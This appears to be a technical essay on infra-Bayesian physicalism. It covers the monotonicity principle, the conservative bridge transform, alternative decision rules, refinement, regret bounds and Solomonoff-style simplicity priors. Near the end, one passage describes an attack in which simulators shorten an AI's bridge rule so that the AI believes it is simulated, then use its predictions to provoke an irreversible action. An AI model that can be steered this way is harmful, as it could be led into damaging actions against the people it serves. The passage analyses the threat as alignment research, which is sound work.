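Several of the proofs will not carry over because they rely on the monotonicity principle, as Ogren notes. The way the article sets up the agent's belief also relies on it. The article describes the universe by a finite collection of possible measurements, applies the original transform, and then takes what remains as the collection grows. This works because each new measurement can only narrow the belief about which copies exist. Under the conservative transform, the belief is not guaranteed to narrow, since a new measurement may reveal a copy that the coarser description had excluded.

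## Whether other ways of choosing with sets of probabilities avoid it

The conservative bridge transform changes what an agent can believe but keeps the worst-case rule. A reader of the original articles on infra-Bayesianism suggested changing the rule instead, for example to Hurwicz's rule or minimax regret, which both date from around 1950.

An example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a computation amounts to a person in pain, and the agent counts that pain once no matter how many times the computation runs. The computation may already be running somewhere the agent can't observe. The agent has no idea how likely this is, so its credal set contains every probability q from 0 to 1 that it is. Someone offers the agent a reward worth 0.01 for running the computation.

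| | Loss if it already runs unseen | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Not creating it | 1 | 0 |
| Creating it | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This is a minimal version of Matolcsi's torture and ice cream deal. The expected loss is q if the agent doesn't create the computation and 0.99 if it does. Murphy sets q to 1, so an agent following the worst-case rule creates the computation, because 0.99 is less than 1.

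### Giving the best case some weight

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in a three-page note in February 1951. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, the agent fixes a weight in advance and scores each option by the weighted average of its worst and best cases. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) also credits Hurwicz with extending the rule to sets of probabilities. For losses, with weight w on the worst case, the score is

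w × highest expected loss + (1 − w) × lowest expected loss,

and the agent picks the act with the lowest score. The worst-case rule is the special case w = 1.

With w = 0.9, not creating the computation scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and creating it scores 0.99. Lower scores are better, so the agent refuses. It would accept only if w were above 0.99 or the reward were above 0.1. The agent counts the pain at a tenth of its weight, which still outweighs a small reward. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) mentions a proposal to read w as the agent's own probability that the uncertainty will turn out badly for it. On that reading, the agent refuses if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the uncertainty will turn out well.

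The rule also works with beliefs from the original bridge transform. For the agent that wants the program connected to the faulty lamp not to run, the highest expected loss is still 1 for every act, but the lowest is 0 if the agent unplugs the lamp, 0.3 if it leaves the lamp alone and 1 if it repairs the wire. With w = 0.9 the scores are 0.9, 0.93 and 1, so the agent unplugs the lamp. Kosoy and Appel's proof that L and L^max lead to the same choices does not apply here, because it concerns only the highest expected loss.

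These figures use only the members of the belief with a total mass of 1, because an ultracontribution also contains the contribution with no mass, which would make the lowest expected loss 0 for every act. This restriction fails when the agent considers a particular case. If the agent keeps only the members that put no mass on "lamp on", none of them has a total mass above 0.65, so the rule has none left to use. A physicalist theory based on Hurwicz's rule would therefore need another way to represent beliefs.

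Hurwicz also proved that several harmless-looking conditions force a rule to ignore everything between the best case and the worst. Suppose it does not matter which world receives which utility, and merging two worlds changes nothing if neither option distinguishes between them. Compare two options whose utilities in three worlds are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Merging the first two worlds leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are equally good because they differ only in order. For the same reason, (1, 1, 0) is as good as (0, 1, 1). The agent must then be indifferent between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), although the latter is better in one world and worse in none. The worst-case rule is also indifferent between them, so this is no reason to prefer it.

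Hurwicz's rule does worse than the worst-case rule on consistency over time. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) cites a result by Epstein and Schneider that the worst-case rule is consistent if the set of distributions is "rectangular", which roughly means that Murphy can choose afresh at each stage. Hurwicz's rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, can be inconsistent even when the set is rectangular.

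The painful computation shows how. Suppose the offer may never come, and that in this case the computation certainly does not run, so the loss is 0. The agent again allows every probability. Before it knows whether the offer will come, it compares two plans:

| | Worst case | Best case | Score with w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to refuse | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Plan to accept | 0.99 | 0 | 0.891 |

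The agent plans to accept. When the offer comes, the score for accepting rises to 0.99 and the agent wants to refuse. During planning, both plans have the same best case, in which no offer comes, so only their worst cases matter and the rule agrees with Murphy.

This is a serious problem for using Hurwicz's rule in infra-Bayesianism, where an agent ranks whole policies and its update preserves that ranking. An agent that ranked policies by Hurwicz's rule and kept to its plan would create the computation. The rule can therefore avoid the monotonicity principle in a single choice but lead to the same behaviour when the agent plans ahead.

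### Minimising regret

Under minimax regret, which Sinn (1980) credits to Niehans (1948) and Savage (1951), the agent chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. An act's regret in a given state is its loss minus the lowest loss of any available act in that state.

If the painful computation already runs, creating it and collecting the reward is best, so refusing has a regret of 0.01. If it does not run, refusing is best, and creating it has a regret of 0.99. The agent therefore refuses. It also plans to refuse when the offer may never come, because both plans have zero regret if the offer does not come.

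The drawback is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the agent also has a switch that stops the computation if it is already running and starts it if it isn't.

| | Regret if it already runs | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not creating it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Creating it | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Using the switch | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent does not use the switch, but the switch's presence makes it create the computation and so cause pain. This does not happen if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between refusing and using the switch, because its expected loss is then 0.5 in either state, which it prefers to creating the computation.

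Hurwicz's rule avoids this problem because each act's score depends on that act alone. Some decision theorists reject minimax regret because it is sensitive to extra options. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, instead uses this sensitivity to identify when an agent perceives its uncertainty as ambiguous.

The same sensitivity makes the agent inconsistent over time. Suppose it must decide first about the switch and then about creating the computation. When it compares whole plans, the best is to leave the switch alone and then create the computation. But once the switch is no longer an option, the agent recalculates its regrets over the two remaining acts and refuses to create the computation. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives a similar example about ordering dinner, and reasons both for keeping the original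 menu of plans and for using only those still open. An agent that kept the original menu would be consistent here, but it would create the computation.

The same article cites Epstein and Le Breton's theorem that any rule which departs from expected utility and meets certain minimal conditions is inconsistent in this way. The infra-Bayesian update avoids the problem for the worst-case rule by letting branches that did not happen affect later choices. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) derived a dynamically consistent form of minimax regret from axioms, for problems in which an agent sees data and then acts. That derivation does not cover beliefs about which computations run.

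### Leaving the choice open

Peter Walley's criterion of maximality rules out an act only if some other act has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set, so it can leave some pairs of acts unranked. For the painful computation, the expected loss of refusing minus that of creating is q − 0.99, which ranges from −0.99 to 0.01. Neither act has a lower expected loss under every distribution, so maximality permits both.

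| Rule | Value of not creating it | Value of creating it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 0.99 | Create |
| Hurwicz, w = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | Refuse |
| Minimax regret | 0.01 | 0.99 | Refuse |
| Maximality | no single value | no single value | Either |

This result is typical, because maximality can permit many acts. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the rules using an example in which a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7, and an agent chooses among six bets. The worst-case rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 on either side. Maximality permits that bet and three others, including one that pays 4 on tails only and one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the first of these two with probability 20% and the second with probability 80% has an expected payoff of 2.4 on either side, so maximality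 permits a bet that has a lower expected payoff than a mixture of other bets whichever side lands.

A stricter criterion, E-admissibility, permits only acts that are best under at least one distribution in the set, so it excludes the bet that pays 2.35. It gives the same result as the weaker criterion in the case of the painful computation, because the two always agree when there are only two acts. Refusing is best if q is below 0.99, and creating the computation is best if q is above 0.99.

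Troffaes also proves that every act chosen by the worst-case rule is maximal. So whenever the worst-case rule recommends creating a painful computation, maximality permits the agent to create it but does not require this. If the agent's beliefs become precise enough to rule out every q of 0.99 or more, refusing is the only maximal act. But an agent that uses the original bridge transform can never rule these values out, because its beliefs always allow that the computation already runs.

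Neither regret nor maximality can be applied to the bridge transform without further work. Both compare acts under the same distribution, and Troffaes assumes that the agent's choice does not affect the state of the world. In the lamp example, each act has its own belief set, so both rules need a way to pair the members of one set with those of another. If any pairing is allowed, the largest regret is 0.7 for unplugging the lamp and 1 for each of the other acts, so an agent that minimizes its largest regret unplugs the lamp. Maximality permits all three acts, including the repair that makes the program certain to run.

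### A baseline between the best and the worst

The reader of Matolcsi's essay who gave the minefield example also proposed a remedy. Murphy would push outcomes towards those of a world at maximum entropy, one so randomised that further random changes make no difference to it on average. The designer would assign this state a utility of 0, and Murphy would make the agent's utility as close to 0 as possible. In a place designed to maximise suffering, Murphy would therefore help a saboteur.

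The reader gave no worked-out mathematics and admitted not knowing how this would affect the theory's proofs, but one can still calculate what the rule would do in simple cases. Each act has a range of expected utilities over the belief set. If the whole range is above 0, the rule uses the lowest value, as the worst-case rule does. If the whole range is below 0, it uses the highest. If the range includes 0, the act is worth 0.

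Let b be the loss in the maximum-entropy world. If the agent refuses to create the painful computation, its expected loss can be anything from 0 to 1, so Murphy sets it to b. The loss from creating the computation is still 0.99, so the agent refuses exactly when b is below 0.99. If a randomised world contains no such computation, b is 0 and the proposal works. If a randomised world is so large that the computation happens somewhere by chance, b is 1 and the agent creates the computation, as before. The proposal therefore replaces a question about Murphy with one about the baseline. That question is hard to answer because the entropy of a state depends on how one describes it, and the theory's hypotheses describe the physical world in different terms.

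The rule also lacks the guarantee that motivated the worst-case rule. It assigns a value of 0 both to an act that might lower utility by 1 or raise it by 0.001 and to an act that might lower it by 0.001 or raise it by 1. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two acts, and it prefers either to a certain loss of 0.001.

The proposed valuation can also make hedging look harmful. Suppose one act has a utility of −1 in one state and 0 in another, and a second act has these utilities reversed. If the agent allows every probability, each act is worth 0, because Murphy picks the harmless state. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected utility of −0.5 in both states, so it is worth −0.5. Under the worst-case rule, each act would be worth −1, and the coin toss would raise the value to −0.5. No set of probabilities used with the worst-case rule could reproduce the proposed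 valuation, so the existing mathematics of infradistributions would not apply to it.

### One precise distribution

If the agent keeps the worst-case rule but is sure that q is 1/2, Murphy has no choice to make. The expected loss is 0.5 for refusing and 0.99 for creating the computation, so the agent refuses. Precise probabilities might therefore seem to solve the problem.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism they don't, because the precise probabilities are for outputs and physical states, not for whether a computation runs. With the unplugged lamp, the program counted as running when the agent gave each output a probability of exactly 1/2. In full, a member of Br(Θ) in that case consists of four masses:

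| Output | Realised facts | Mass | After relabelling every output as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | α = {0}, program runs | a | deleted by the filter |
| 0 | α = {0, 1}, program does not run | b | b on output 1 |
| 1 | α = {1}, program runs | c | c on output 1 |
| 1 | α = {0, 1}, program does not run | d | d on output 1 |

If the total mass is 1, then a + b = 1/2 and c + d = 1/2. After the relabelling, output 1 has mass b + c + d, which the belief limits to 1/2. Since c + d equals 1/2, b must be 0. Relabelling every output as 0 shows in the same way that d is 0. Every contribution of full mass therefore gives "not running" probability b + d = 0.

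Kosoy told a reader that on Bayesian hypotheses the bridge transform degenerates in this way, so that more or less all programs are always running. The "more or less" is needed because Br(Θ) also has members with less than full mass. One of them has b = 1/2 and no other mass, so an agent that wants the program to run still has a worst expected loss of 1/2. An agent that wants it not to run has a worst expected loss of 1, which occurs at a = c = 1/2. Proposition 2.4 also holds when the belief contains only one full distribution, so the monotonicity principle still applies when beliefs are precise.

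This is why Kosoy requires Knightian uncertainty about a program's output before an agent can ask whether the universe runs it. The same calculation shows how much uncertainty the agent needs. Suppose the probability of output 0 can be anything from l to u. The two relabellings now require

a + b + d ≤ u and b + c + d ≤ 1 − l.

Adding these and using a + b + c + d = 1 gives b + d ≤ u − l, and some member of Br(Θ) reaches this limit. So when nothing in the world depends on the program, the highest probability that it does not run is u − l, the width of the agent's range of probabilities for the output.

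| Probability of output 0 | Highest probability that the program does not run |
|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 0 |
| exactly 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 |

An agent that is sure of a program's output and an agent that thinks the output is a fair coin flip both lack Knightian uncertainty about it. Giving up Knightian uncertainty would therefore remove the distinction between running a program and not running it, and an agent needs that distinction to act on a preference for fewer programs to be run.

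Convexity does not produce the principle either. Suppose the agent's belief about the painful computation contains only q = 0 and q = 1, with no mixtures. The worst expected loss is still 1 for refusing and 0.99 for creating the computation, so the agent still creates it. Adding mixtures never changes a worst case, because an average cannot exceed the highest value averaged. If the belief contains every q from 0 to 0.98, it is convex, but the worst expected loss of refusing is 0.98 and the agent refuses. Only the first belief includes the possibility that the computation is certainly running already, whatever the agent does. The original bridge transform makes every belief include this possibility, and the worst-case rule then ignores every other possibility the belief contains.

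## What refinement and learning lose without the principle

Under the original bridge transform, every belief leaves open the possibility that the universe runs every computation. As a result, when the agent learns more about the world, or describes the same world in finer detail, its conclusions about which computations run can only get narrower. The conservative transform lacks this mathematical benefit. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel expected its loss to damage an agent's ability to learn, but did not say how.

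### Learning more and looking closer

An agent can refine a belief by ruling something out, which shrinks the set of contributions. Proposition 2.9 of the 2021 article covers this case:

if Θ₁ ⊆ Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) ⊆ Br(Θ₂).

A contribution passes the relabelling test for Θ₁ if every relabelling gives a member of Θ₁. Every member of Θ₁ is also a member of Θ₂, so a contribution that passes the test for Θ₁ also passes it for Θ₂.

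An agent can also refine a belief by describing the world in more detail. Let t be a function that turns a detailed physical state into a coarse one, such as the positions of some atoms into the position of a tennis ball. Write t(Θ) for the belief that results from replacing every physical state x with t(x). Proposition 2.10 states that

t(Br(Θ)) ⊆ Br(t(Θ)).

On the left, the agent uses the detailed description to work out which computations run, then forgets the detail. On the right, it forgets the detail first. The proposition means that the coarse description allows every case the detailed one allows. This holds because the relabelling and the filter depend only on y and α, so the agent can coarsen the physical state before or after applying them and get the same result.

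By Proposition 2.11, adding detail to the description does not change the conclusion about which computations run if the new detail depends on the outputs of programs only through the coarse state. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin whenever the faulty lamp is on. Adding the coin to the description does not change the conclusion, because the coin gives no information about the output beyond what the lamp already gives.

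Under the original transform, neither kind of refinement ever raises the worst expected loss of a given act, whatever the agent's loss function is. The worst expected loss is a maximum over the belief set, and a smaller set cannot have a higher maximum.

### Why any computation might be running

Suppose a coarse description of a room mentions only a closed box. A finer description adds a display inside the box that shows the output of some program. Under the finer description, the universe runs the program. By Proposition 2.10, the belief the agent derives from the coarse description must include this case. But the coarse description also fits a room with an empty box, so the agent has to allow for the program running there too.

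The same argument works for any description. Suppose we add a record of the true outputs to each physical state in a member of Θ. Only the true output is then consistent with the physical world, so α = {y} and the universe runs every program. If the agent forgets the record, it gets back the original member of Θ with α = {y} attached. By Proposition 2.10, Br(Θ) must contain this contribution.

Apart from Proposition 2.10, this derivation uses only two facts about the original transform: dropping α from the result gives back the original belief, and a universe that records a program's output counts as running the program. Any other transform with these three properties would also leave open the possibility that everything runs, so an agent that wanted a program not to run would have the same worst expected loss whatever it did. Any transform that avoids this must therefore also give up one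 of the three properties, which means the conflict with refinement doesn't come from the particular way Kosoy built the conservative transform.

### When knowing more raises the loss

Ogren gives an example in which the conservative transform violates Proposition 2.9. A program returns 1 or 2, and the physical world has only one possible state. Under total ignorance, the agent's belief contains every contribution on the two outputs. Every relabelling therefore gives a contribution in the belief, so all the mass can have α = {1, 2}. The conservative transform keeps only the cases that realise as little as possible, so the program does not run.

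Now the agent learns that the output is 1. Its new belief is a subset of the old one. Mass on output 1 with α = {1, 2} fails the test, because relabelling 1 as 2 gives an output that the belief excludes. The only α left is {1}, so the program certainly runs. If the agent's loss is 1 when the program runs and 0 otherwise, learning the output has raised its worst expected loss from 0 to 1.

If we know only that the probability of output 1 is between l and u, the highest probability that the program does not run is u − l. Every maximal element with a total mass of 1 gives exactly this probability, and the other maximal elements put no more mass on the program running than these do. If running is bad, the worst expected loss under the conservative transform is therefore 1 − (u − l).

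| Probability of output 1 | Worst expected loss if running is good (either transform) | If running is bad (original transform) | If running is bad (conservative transform) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| exactly 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| exactly 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every other belief in the table is a subset of the one in the top row. The values 0.6 and 0.5 come from members with a total mass below 1. Knowledge helps an agent that wants the program to run. For an agent that wants it not to run, knowledge makes no difference under the original transform and makes the agent's prospects look worse under the conservative transform.

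The bottom row is easy to defend, since an agent can know an output only if something has computed it. The top row is strange because, as Ogren points out, total ignorance should leave every combination of outputs and physics possible, but the conservative transform turns it into a confident claim that computations and physics are unrelated.

An agent can avoid this by stating its ignorance directly as a belief over pairs (y, α). The set of all contributions on pairs in which y belongs to α meets both conditions for a computationalist hypothesis, and it allows the program either to run or not. If running is bad, the worst expected loss under this hypothesis is 1, and learning the output cannot raise that loss. If one computationalist hypothesis is a subset of another, its worst expected loss is never higher than the other's. The failure therefore comes from the step that turns a physical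 description into a hypothesis.

### One room described twice

Proposition 2.10 also fails for the conservative transform, and the closed box is a counterexample. The coarse description has one physical state, "there is a box". The fine description has two, "the display shows 1" and "the display shows 2". The agent does not know the program's output but knows that the display matches it.

Under the fine description, the belief allows output 1 only with a display of 1, and output 2 only with a display of 2. If some mass had output 1, a display of 1 and α = {1, 2}, relabelling the output as 2 would give output 2 with a display of 1, which the belief excludes. So α must be {1} when the output is 1 and, by the same reasoning, {2} when it is 2, which means the program certainly runs.

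If the agent forgets the display before applying the transform, it is left with one physical state and total ignorance about the output. This is the top row of the table, where the program does not run. The two conclusions share only the contribution with no mass, even though the agent has learned nothing between them and the room is the same.

The faulty lamp example is more gradual. Its wire works with probability 0.3, and otherwise the lamp is off or on at random. Suppose the computer also logs the output and nobody has intervened.

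| What the description mentions | Worst expected loss if running is good (either transform) | If running is bad (original transform) | If running is bad (conservative transform) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the details | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The lamp | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The lamp and whether the wire works | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The lamp, the wire and the log | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the conservative transform, the agent in effect treats each description as complete. That would be harmless if the agent knew it had the most detailed description possible, but a physicalist agent has hypotheses at many levels of detail and cannot tell whether a more detailed one exists. If two of its hypotheses describe the same world at different levels of detail, its average loss depends on how its prior weights the two descriptions.

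### What a coarse hypothesis guarantees

This matters because infra-Bayesian agents are supposed to work with incomplete hypotheses, whose worst-case value holds however the unspecified parts turn out. Refinement extends this to computations. Under the original transform, the worst expected loss an agent calculates from a coarse description remains an upper bound after someone adds detail.

Suppose an agent loses 1 if a program doesn't run, and loses 0.01 if it runs the program itself. A coarse description mentions nothing else that runs the program, so the agent runs it and expects a loss of 0.01. If a hidden machine was running the program all along, the agent didn't need to run it, but its loss is still the 0.01 it expected.

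Now suppose the agent loses 1 if the program does run. With the conservative transform and the same coarse description, the agent leaves the program alone and expects a loss of 0. If the hidden machine exists, the loss is 1, so the calculated limit was wrong even though everything in the coarse description was true.

The original transform is not much better in this second case, because it gives a limit of 1 for every act, which is correct but doesn't help in choosing between them. When the loss obeys the monotonicity principle, the two transforms agree, so the limits from the conservative transform remain valid too. Other agents can now calculate a loss that distinguishes between their options, but they can rely on it only if the description includes everything that runs the programs they care about.

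### Evidence that a program does not run

When Kosoy proposed the conservative transform, she added that the monotonicity principle still expresses something true about learning in the new framework. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it cannot confidently learn that one is not. She said this limits the kind of guarantees one can hope to prove.

Suppose a machine has a lamp that responds to each of a series of programs. The lamp always matches the program's output if it is connected, and matches half the time if it is unplugged. The agent watches the lamp for ten programs, then works out the outputs itself and finds that all ten match. This result is 1,024 times as likely with a connected lamp as with an unplugged one. The agent can now be fairly confident that the machine will also run the eleventh program, whose output the agent has not worked out.

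If the lamp instead matches only five times out of ten, the agent can conclude that this lamp is not connected, but not that nothing runs the programs. Another hypothesis adds a sealed log that records every output, and it predicts the same observations. If the agent gave the sealed log a probability of 0.2 relative to the hypothesis without it, that probability is still 0.2 however many lamps the agent observes. Under the conservative transform, an agent may start out confident that a program runs nowhere, but its confidence that there is no such log has to come from its prior.

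The literature on imprecise probability describes a related problem under the name "belief inertia". Let q be the probability that a program runs, and suppose an agent's belief set contains every q from 0 to 1. The agent then sees evidence that has probability a if the program runs and b if it does not. Applying Bayes' rule to each member of the set gives

new probability = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

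As long as a and b are both above 0, this still takes every value from 0 to 1 as q does. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely if the program does not run leaves the agent's range unchanged. With a starting range of 0.01 to 0.99, the same evidence would lower the upper end to about 0.09. The inertia comes from including the extreme values, 0 and 1, which no evidence can move unless it rules out one of the answers.

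The infra-Bayesian update doesn't remove the inertia. Suppose the agent's utility would have been 0 without the evidence. After the update, a bet that pays 1 if the program runs is worth 0, because Murphy can set q to 0, and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't run is also worth 0, because Murphy can set q to 1. Both bets were worth 0 before the evidence too.

Infra-Bayesian agents usually avoid the problem by shifting probability between hypotheses. The original bridge transform partly prevents this, because under every hypothesis the probability that the program runs can be as high as 1. The inertia affects only this upper bound, which is what matters to an agent that wants the program not to run.

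The conservative transform allows hypotheses whose upper end is lower, and evidence can shift weight towards them when they predict different observations. Evidence cannot do this when the alternative is a sealed log, because both hypotheses then give the evidence the same probability. Kosoy's asymmetry therefore remains without the monotonicity principle.

### Regret when the learner sees its rewards

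Learning theorists often measure a learner by its regret, which here means how much less reward it earns than it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. This differs from the regret in the minimax regret rule, which compares acts within a single state. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses an "arm", sees an outcome and receives a reward. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied a version in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. In each round, an adversary may choose any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm.

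Let V* be the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm under the true hypothesis. After T rounds,

regret = T × V* − expected total reward.

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Kosoy proved that for a class of hypotheses given by linear equations, an algorithm can keep regret to about √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Playing a hundred times as many rounds then reduces the average shortfall about tenfold.

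The thesis gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The hypothesis fixes the average total and leaves the division to the adversary. The algorithm achieves low regret without learning how the residents divide their trips.

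In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the theory to a much wider class of problems. They defined a quantity that measures how much regret a learner must risk against hypotheses that it can't yet tell apart from its current estimate. If this quantity shrinks quickly enough as the learner's estimates improve, and the estimation errors themselves grow slowly enough, regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. If the quantity shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this. They also obtained regret bounds of order √T for problems in which each episode has several steps and the adversary influences the transitions between states. The best earlier bound for these problems grew as T^(2/3).

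Several hypotheses can be true at once in this framework, since one may describe the environment more fully than another. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis receives, on average, at least roughly the highest worst-case value of any true hypothesis. A learner can therefore start with a coarse hypothesis and benefit from a finer one later, without losing what the coarse one guaranteed. Kosoy and Appel wanted refinement to work this way in the physicalist theory.

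These algorithms can be too slow to run in practice. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) identified a special case in which a learner can achieve regret of order √T, again up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time. They also proved that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so fast algorithms for them are very unlikely to exist.

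In a simpler algorithm that Kosoy and Pathak use as a warm-up, the learner keeps a record of the average outcomes it considers possible. It plays one arm for a block of rounds and enlarges the record only if the block's average outcome falls outside the record. The learner never discovers options that the adversary never uses, but this does no harm because those options never reduce the reward.

### The gap for physicalist agents

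None of these results covers physicalist agents. In all three works, the reward is a known function of the arm and the outcome, both of which the learner sees, so an option that the learner never discovers cannot have lowered its reward. A physicalist loss depends on y and α, and the agent may never see the part of α that matters to it, so a computation can increase the agent's loss without ever being discovered.

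To see the difference, suppose the agent receives the earlier offer about the painful computation in every round, with a new computation each time. Accepting gives a loss of 0.99. Refusing gives a loss of 1 if the computation already runs unseen and 0 if it does not. The agent has two hypotheses, one that every such computation already runs in a sealed machine and one that none does. Its observations will never distinguish them.

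| Policy | Regret per round if they already run | Regret per round if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0.01 | 0 |
| Always accept | 0 | 0.99 |
| Accept with probability 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

No policy can keep both figures below 0.0099. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T on at least one of the hypotheses, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. The agent can still do well on average according to its prior.

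The monotonicity principle only partly removes this difficulty. If the computation is good and running it adds 0.01 to the loss, an agent that can't detect a hidden copy may run it unnecessarily in every round, and the same arithmetic applies. But running it at least guarantees the agent the loss it calculated from the hypothesis without hidden copies, whereas refusing to run the painful computation does not.

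The regret bounds for bandits with linear hypotheses may also not carry over to physicalist agents. Those results use credal sets defined by equations, and Kosoy notes that simple bandits in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The original bridge transform produces conclusions that look like inequalities, such as "the program runs with probability at least 0.3". This does not show that physicalist agents learn badly, because beliefs about computations are not bandit hypotheses.

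Kosoy has sketched what learning could mean for a physicalist agent. She argues that an agent cannot, in general, learn which hypothesis about the physical universe is true, because some experiments are traps that do irreversible damage. It can instead learn mathematical facts by running programs on a simulator, then use them to plan according to its prior about physics. The sketch includes a condition that limits the agent's regret, but no proof that any algorithm meets it.

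The condition leaves out the side effects of running programs on the simulator, including any suffering in the programs. Kosoy leaves them out because learning usually requires unlimited experiments, and an agent that counts the side effects of each one can't experiment freely. Suffering in those programs would deter only an agent that doesn't obey the monotonicity principle. Such an agent may want to avoid running a program that it can understand only by running it.

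In April 2025 Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism now that the monotonicity principle was no longer necessary. Nobody had yet settled on a definition of regret for physicalist agents or proved a regret bound for them, with or without the principle. Dropping the principle provably harms refinement, but the harm to learning that Kosoy and Appel expected is still a conjecture.

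## Whether Occam's razor survives without the principle

An agent can't observe whether a sealed machine is running a painful computation, so its confidence that no such machine exists has to come from its prior. People usually dismiss this possibility using Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are preferable. Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses two versions of the razor, and removing the monotonicity principle affects them differently.

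The simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. This can conflict with the sparseness assumption, which holds that the universe runs no more computations than the agent's beliefs require. A universe that runs every program has a very short description, so the simplicity prior favours it, even though no universe runs more computations. A universe that runs only program 731 out of 1,024 runs almost nothing, but its description needs ten bits just to pick out the program.

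### Shorter programs get more weight

Ray Solomonoff introduced the best-known simplicity prior in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are programs for a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer, and each program prints a sequence of bits that stands for everything a learner will observe. A program's weight halves with every extra bit of length. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the prior probability that the observations begin with a string x as

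M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Solomonoff induction predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Suppose only two programs fit the observations so far, one of 8 bits that prints a 1 next and one of 11 bits that prints a 0. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one, so the learner gives the 1 a probability of 8/9.

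The prior can also be a weighted average of probability rules. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists all the rules that a computer can approximate from below and gives the i-th rule the weight 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints i. If a computable process generates the data, the average's predictions become accurate after enough observations.

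That guarantee does not show that the world is simple, since the same kind of result holds for any prior that gives every rule on the list a positive weight. The lengths of the rules affect how soon the predictions become accurate, because the standard upper bound on the learner's total error grows with the length of the true rule. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that these lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, and that no computer can calculate the prior exactly. It concludes that Solomonoff's method does not provide a universal prior for science or artificial intelligence.

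### The cost of locating an observer

Solomonoff's programs output observations, but a theory of physics describes particles or fields. To predict what a camera will record, a learner must add a "bridge rule" to the theory, which specifies where the camera is and how to translate the physics into pixels. Kosoy told Filan that the laws may be simple and elegant while the translation is "something monstrous". She and Appel suspect that the bridge rule takes more bits than the laws of physics.

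One could reply that a bridge rule adds only a fixed number of bits, so a Solomonoff learner will recover after a limited number of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can be much slower. For example, if an agent has to find an n-digit password by trial and error, the number of attempts grows exponentially with n. A rare mistake can also matter a great deal if its consequences are irreversible.

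Bridge rules also give some strange hypotheses short descriptions. The hypotheses of the agent whose camera someone covers with a towel already refer to pixels, so suppose that "when every pixel is black" adds 10 bits and "the fine-structure constant doubles" adds another 10 (this constant sets the strength of electromagnetism). The hypothesis that physics changes in the dark then has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the agent sees before the first blackout counts against it. Many other changes to physics have descriptions about as short, and their weights add up.

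A physicalist hypothesis has no term for "pixel". To make an exception for the covered camera, it would have to describe that camera, or the program that receives its images, in terms of the underlying physics. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this adds about as many bits as there are in the agent's source code. If the code is a million bits long, the exception divides the hypothesis's weight by about 2^1,000,000.

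Kosoy described a more dangerous case to Filan. A civilisation in another universe could simulate an AI and record the simulated observations in something easy to describe, such as the spins of electrons. If this makes the bridge rule 100 bits shorter, the hypothesis that the AI is in the simulation becomes 2^100 times more probable, and the AI becomes practically certain of it. The simulators can then choose the AI's predictions and may use them to provoke an irreversible action. A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rule to shorten, so this advantage disappears, although Kosoy and Appel think such attacks may still be possible.

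If losses depended directly on physical things such as paperclips, the problem would return, because "when all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles" would then be a short hypothesis. The simplicity prior is therefore part of the reason losses depend on α, the realised facts. The monotonicity principle constrains that dependence, but the prior works without the principle.

### The weights come after the transform

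The reason is in Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.2, which combines an agent's hypotheses into a single belief. If the hypotheses are Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on, with prior weights ζ(1), ζ(2) and so on that add up to 1, the agent's total belief about realised facts is

ζ(1) × Br(Θ₁) + ζ(2) × Br(Θ₂) + …,

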